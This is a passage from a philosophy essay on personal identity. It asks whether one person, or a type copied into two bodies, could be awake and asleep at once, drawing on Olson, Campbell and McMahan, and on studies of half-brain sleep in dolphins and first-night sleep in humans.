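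Almost everyone would say there are two people here, one awake and one asleep. Olson agrees that this is the natural description, and he thinks the twins are probably two overlapping animals. But he sees no reason why a single animal could not have two working brains. Since he believes that people are animals, and one animal cannot be two people, such an animal would be one person with two separate mental lives, who might have inconsistent plans without noticing. She could be "both awake and asleep at once", though not both awake and not awake. Olson means that only one of her brains would be producing consciousness at the time.

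Olson's distinction depends on treating sleep as more than the absence of waking. If "asleep" means that a brain is in a certain condition, his two-brained person can be awake because of one brain and asleep because of the other, just as she can have one warm hand and one cold one. If it simply meant "not awake", calling her both awake and asleep would be a contradiction.

Philosophers who count two people usually conclude that people are not animals. Olson asks them what else the two people could be. If each is made of the same matter as the whole animal, then each has both heads and two mental lives. If each consists of whatever she can move or feel, a person would shrink when her leg went numb, and someone who could neither move nor feel anything would have no parts.

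Tim Campbell and Jeff McMahan suggest that a person is made up of the working parts of the brain that are necessary and sufficient for her capacity for consciousness. Olson replies that people can remain conscious after losing either hemisphere of the brain. Neither hemisphere is therefore necessary, and the rest of the brain is not sufficient on its own, so the suggestion would imply that there are no people.

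Campbell and McMahan also hold that a working brain is a different thing from the dead one that replaces it. Olson compares this to saying that a sleeping dog stops existing when it wakes up and a waking dog takes its place. Campbell and McMahan do not believe this about dogs. If the waking M and the sleeping M were two different things in this way, there would be no contradiction in one being awake while the other is asleep, but they would not be one mind.

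Olson's arguments make it harder to dismiss the idea that a single thing could be awake and asleep at once, but they do little to show that M could be. We have a reason to count one person in his imaginary case because there is one animal, with one liver and one circulation. A and B have two of each between them. We could invent a scattered object made of both their bodies, with a waking part and a sleeping part. But it would weigh twice as much as either of them, and the copying would have made it larger. M is more like *Moby-Dick*, which does not get longer when a second copy is printed.

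### Half a brain at a time

Dolphins can sleep with half of the brain while the other half stays awake. *Interhemispheric asymmetry during NREM sleep in the dog* describes this as common to aquatic mammals and birds. Electrical activity looks like sleep in one hemisphere and like waking in the other, so the animal can stay alert. Land mammals, including humans, show no obvious half-brain sleep, but researchers have found smaller differences between their hemispheres.

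In *Night Watch in One Brain Hemisphere during Sleep* (2016), Tamaki, Bang and colleagues looked for such a difference in people who were sleeping badly in an unfamiliar place. Thirty-five healthy young adults took part in three experiments, each with two sleep sessions about a week apart. In the first experiment, the researchers scanned sleepers' brains and measured slow-wave activity, a rhythm of one to four cycles a second that is stronger in deeper sleep. In one of the four brain networks they examined, the default-mode network, which is active when the mind wanders, slow-wave activity during deep sleep was weaker on the left than on the right in the first session. The difference was larger in people who had taken longer to fall asleep (a correlation of −0.68 with the researchers' index of left minus right), and it was gone by the second session.

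In the second experiment, a new group of sleepers heard a beep every second in one ear, with an occasional different sound. During deep sleep in the first session, the unusual sounds produced a stronger response in the left hemisphere. More than 80 per cent of the brief arousals that followed unusual sounds came after one in the right ear, which sends its signals mainly to the left hemisphere. In the third experiment, people had to tap their fingers when they heard a sound in their sleep. They reacted faster in the first session because they woke up sooner.

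Tamaki and colleagues suggest that one hemisphere keeps watch when a person sleeps in a strange place. They recorded only the first sleep cycle, so they could have missed the hemispheres taking turns later in the night. The difference between the hemispheres was confined to a smaller area than in birds and sea mammals.

Later work supports an imbalance between the hemispheres better than it supports the particular location. Tamaki and Sasaki (2019), in *Surveillance During REM Sleep for the First-Night Effect*, found the imbalance again outside REM sleep, the stage in which the eyes move rapidly. But *Examining First Night Effect on Sleep Parameters with hd-EEG in Healthy Individuals* reports lighter sleep on the first night mainly in the right hemisphere, towards the front of the brain. Different regions on the two sides may help to keep watch. *First night effect alters occipital brain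 connectivity in horses* adds that sleepers might be reacting to the electrodes on their heads as well as to strange surroundings.

The human sleepers were all asleep, with part of the brain less deeply asleep than the rest, whereas a dolphin can be awake on the left. Even the human case shows that "awake" and "asleep" do not always divide animals neatly into two groups. An animal can be half asleep in a fairly literal sense. We can describe its state completely by saying what each part of its brain is doing, so we don't need to ask as well whether it is *really* awake.

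A dolphin's hemispheres belong to one animal because of what they do for each other. The waking half looks out for danger to both, and if a shark comes, the whole dolphin swims away. In the experiments, a sound that reached the more watchful hemisphere woke the entire sleeper. A doesn't keep watch for B, so they don't seem to be the waking and sleeping halves of M in the same way. If a burglar climbs through the window in Lima, A will go on adding up figures, and if a fire alarm goes off in Leeds, B will sleep through it.

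A radio link between A's brain and B's might change this. If each brain could wake the other, the two bodies would begin to resemble the hemispheres of a dolphin's brain. Their connection, not their shared type, would then make them parts of one thing, and two people who had never been copies of each other could be connected in the same way.

A type may have parts, but not parts that we can assign to different places. Every complete copy of *Moby-Dick* contains all of its chapters, so we cannot divide the novel into a chapter in Leeds and a chapter in Lima. If M has parts in this sense, they are traits like a good memory and a bad temper. A and B share both traits, and neither trait is the part of M that is awake.

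### Who is awake here?

A road can be wide in one town and narrow in the next, and a saint could perhaps be bent in Rome and straight in Byzantium. We can observe these properties from outside, and the road need not be aware of its width. Being awake, though, usually involves a point of view. To A, the figures are in front, the window is to the left and it is nearly lunchtime, but B is fast asleep and has no such point of view.

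Murphy mostly avoids mental properties when discussing time travellers because he thinks questions about the unity of consciousness distract from the main issue. A chair could visit its younger self and raise the same puzzles about location. Setting consciousness aside is sensible if the question is how one thing can be in two places. But the question about M is whether one subject is awake in Leeds and asleep in Lima, so the unity of consciousness is relevant.

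"M is awake in Leeds" might mean only that a token of M is awake in Leeds. That is true and consistent with "M is asleep in Lima". But it adds nothing to the description of A and B, just as there was nothing more to learn about the Jones family once we knew who was at breakfast and who was in bed.

If the sentence means that M is itself the subject in Leeds, then M must be conscious of the accounts in Leeds and of nothing in Lima, and the subject who is conscious of the accounts must be the same one who is unconscious in bed. Zuboff accepts something close to this, since he thinks one subject can have experiences that are unconnected with each other. But he does not need the word "here" to make the subject's wakefulness relative to a place, because he thinks the subject is simply awake if any body is.

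Olson would resist the claim that a subject can have only one point of view. He asks why nothing could have a disunified consciousness, and complains that philosophers who count two people in the twinning cases have hardly tried to explain why. He may be right, and if so, a two-brained woman could look out of one pair of eyes while the other pair was closed in sleep. We would have to ask which brain she was awake in, and "the left one" would be informative because she has both.

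A has only one brain. If someone phones Leeds and asks A, "Are you awake?", A can say yes. Adding "in Leeds" tells the caller where A is, but it doesn't make A less awake or give the caller any reason to think the person on the line is also asleep in Lima.
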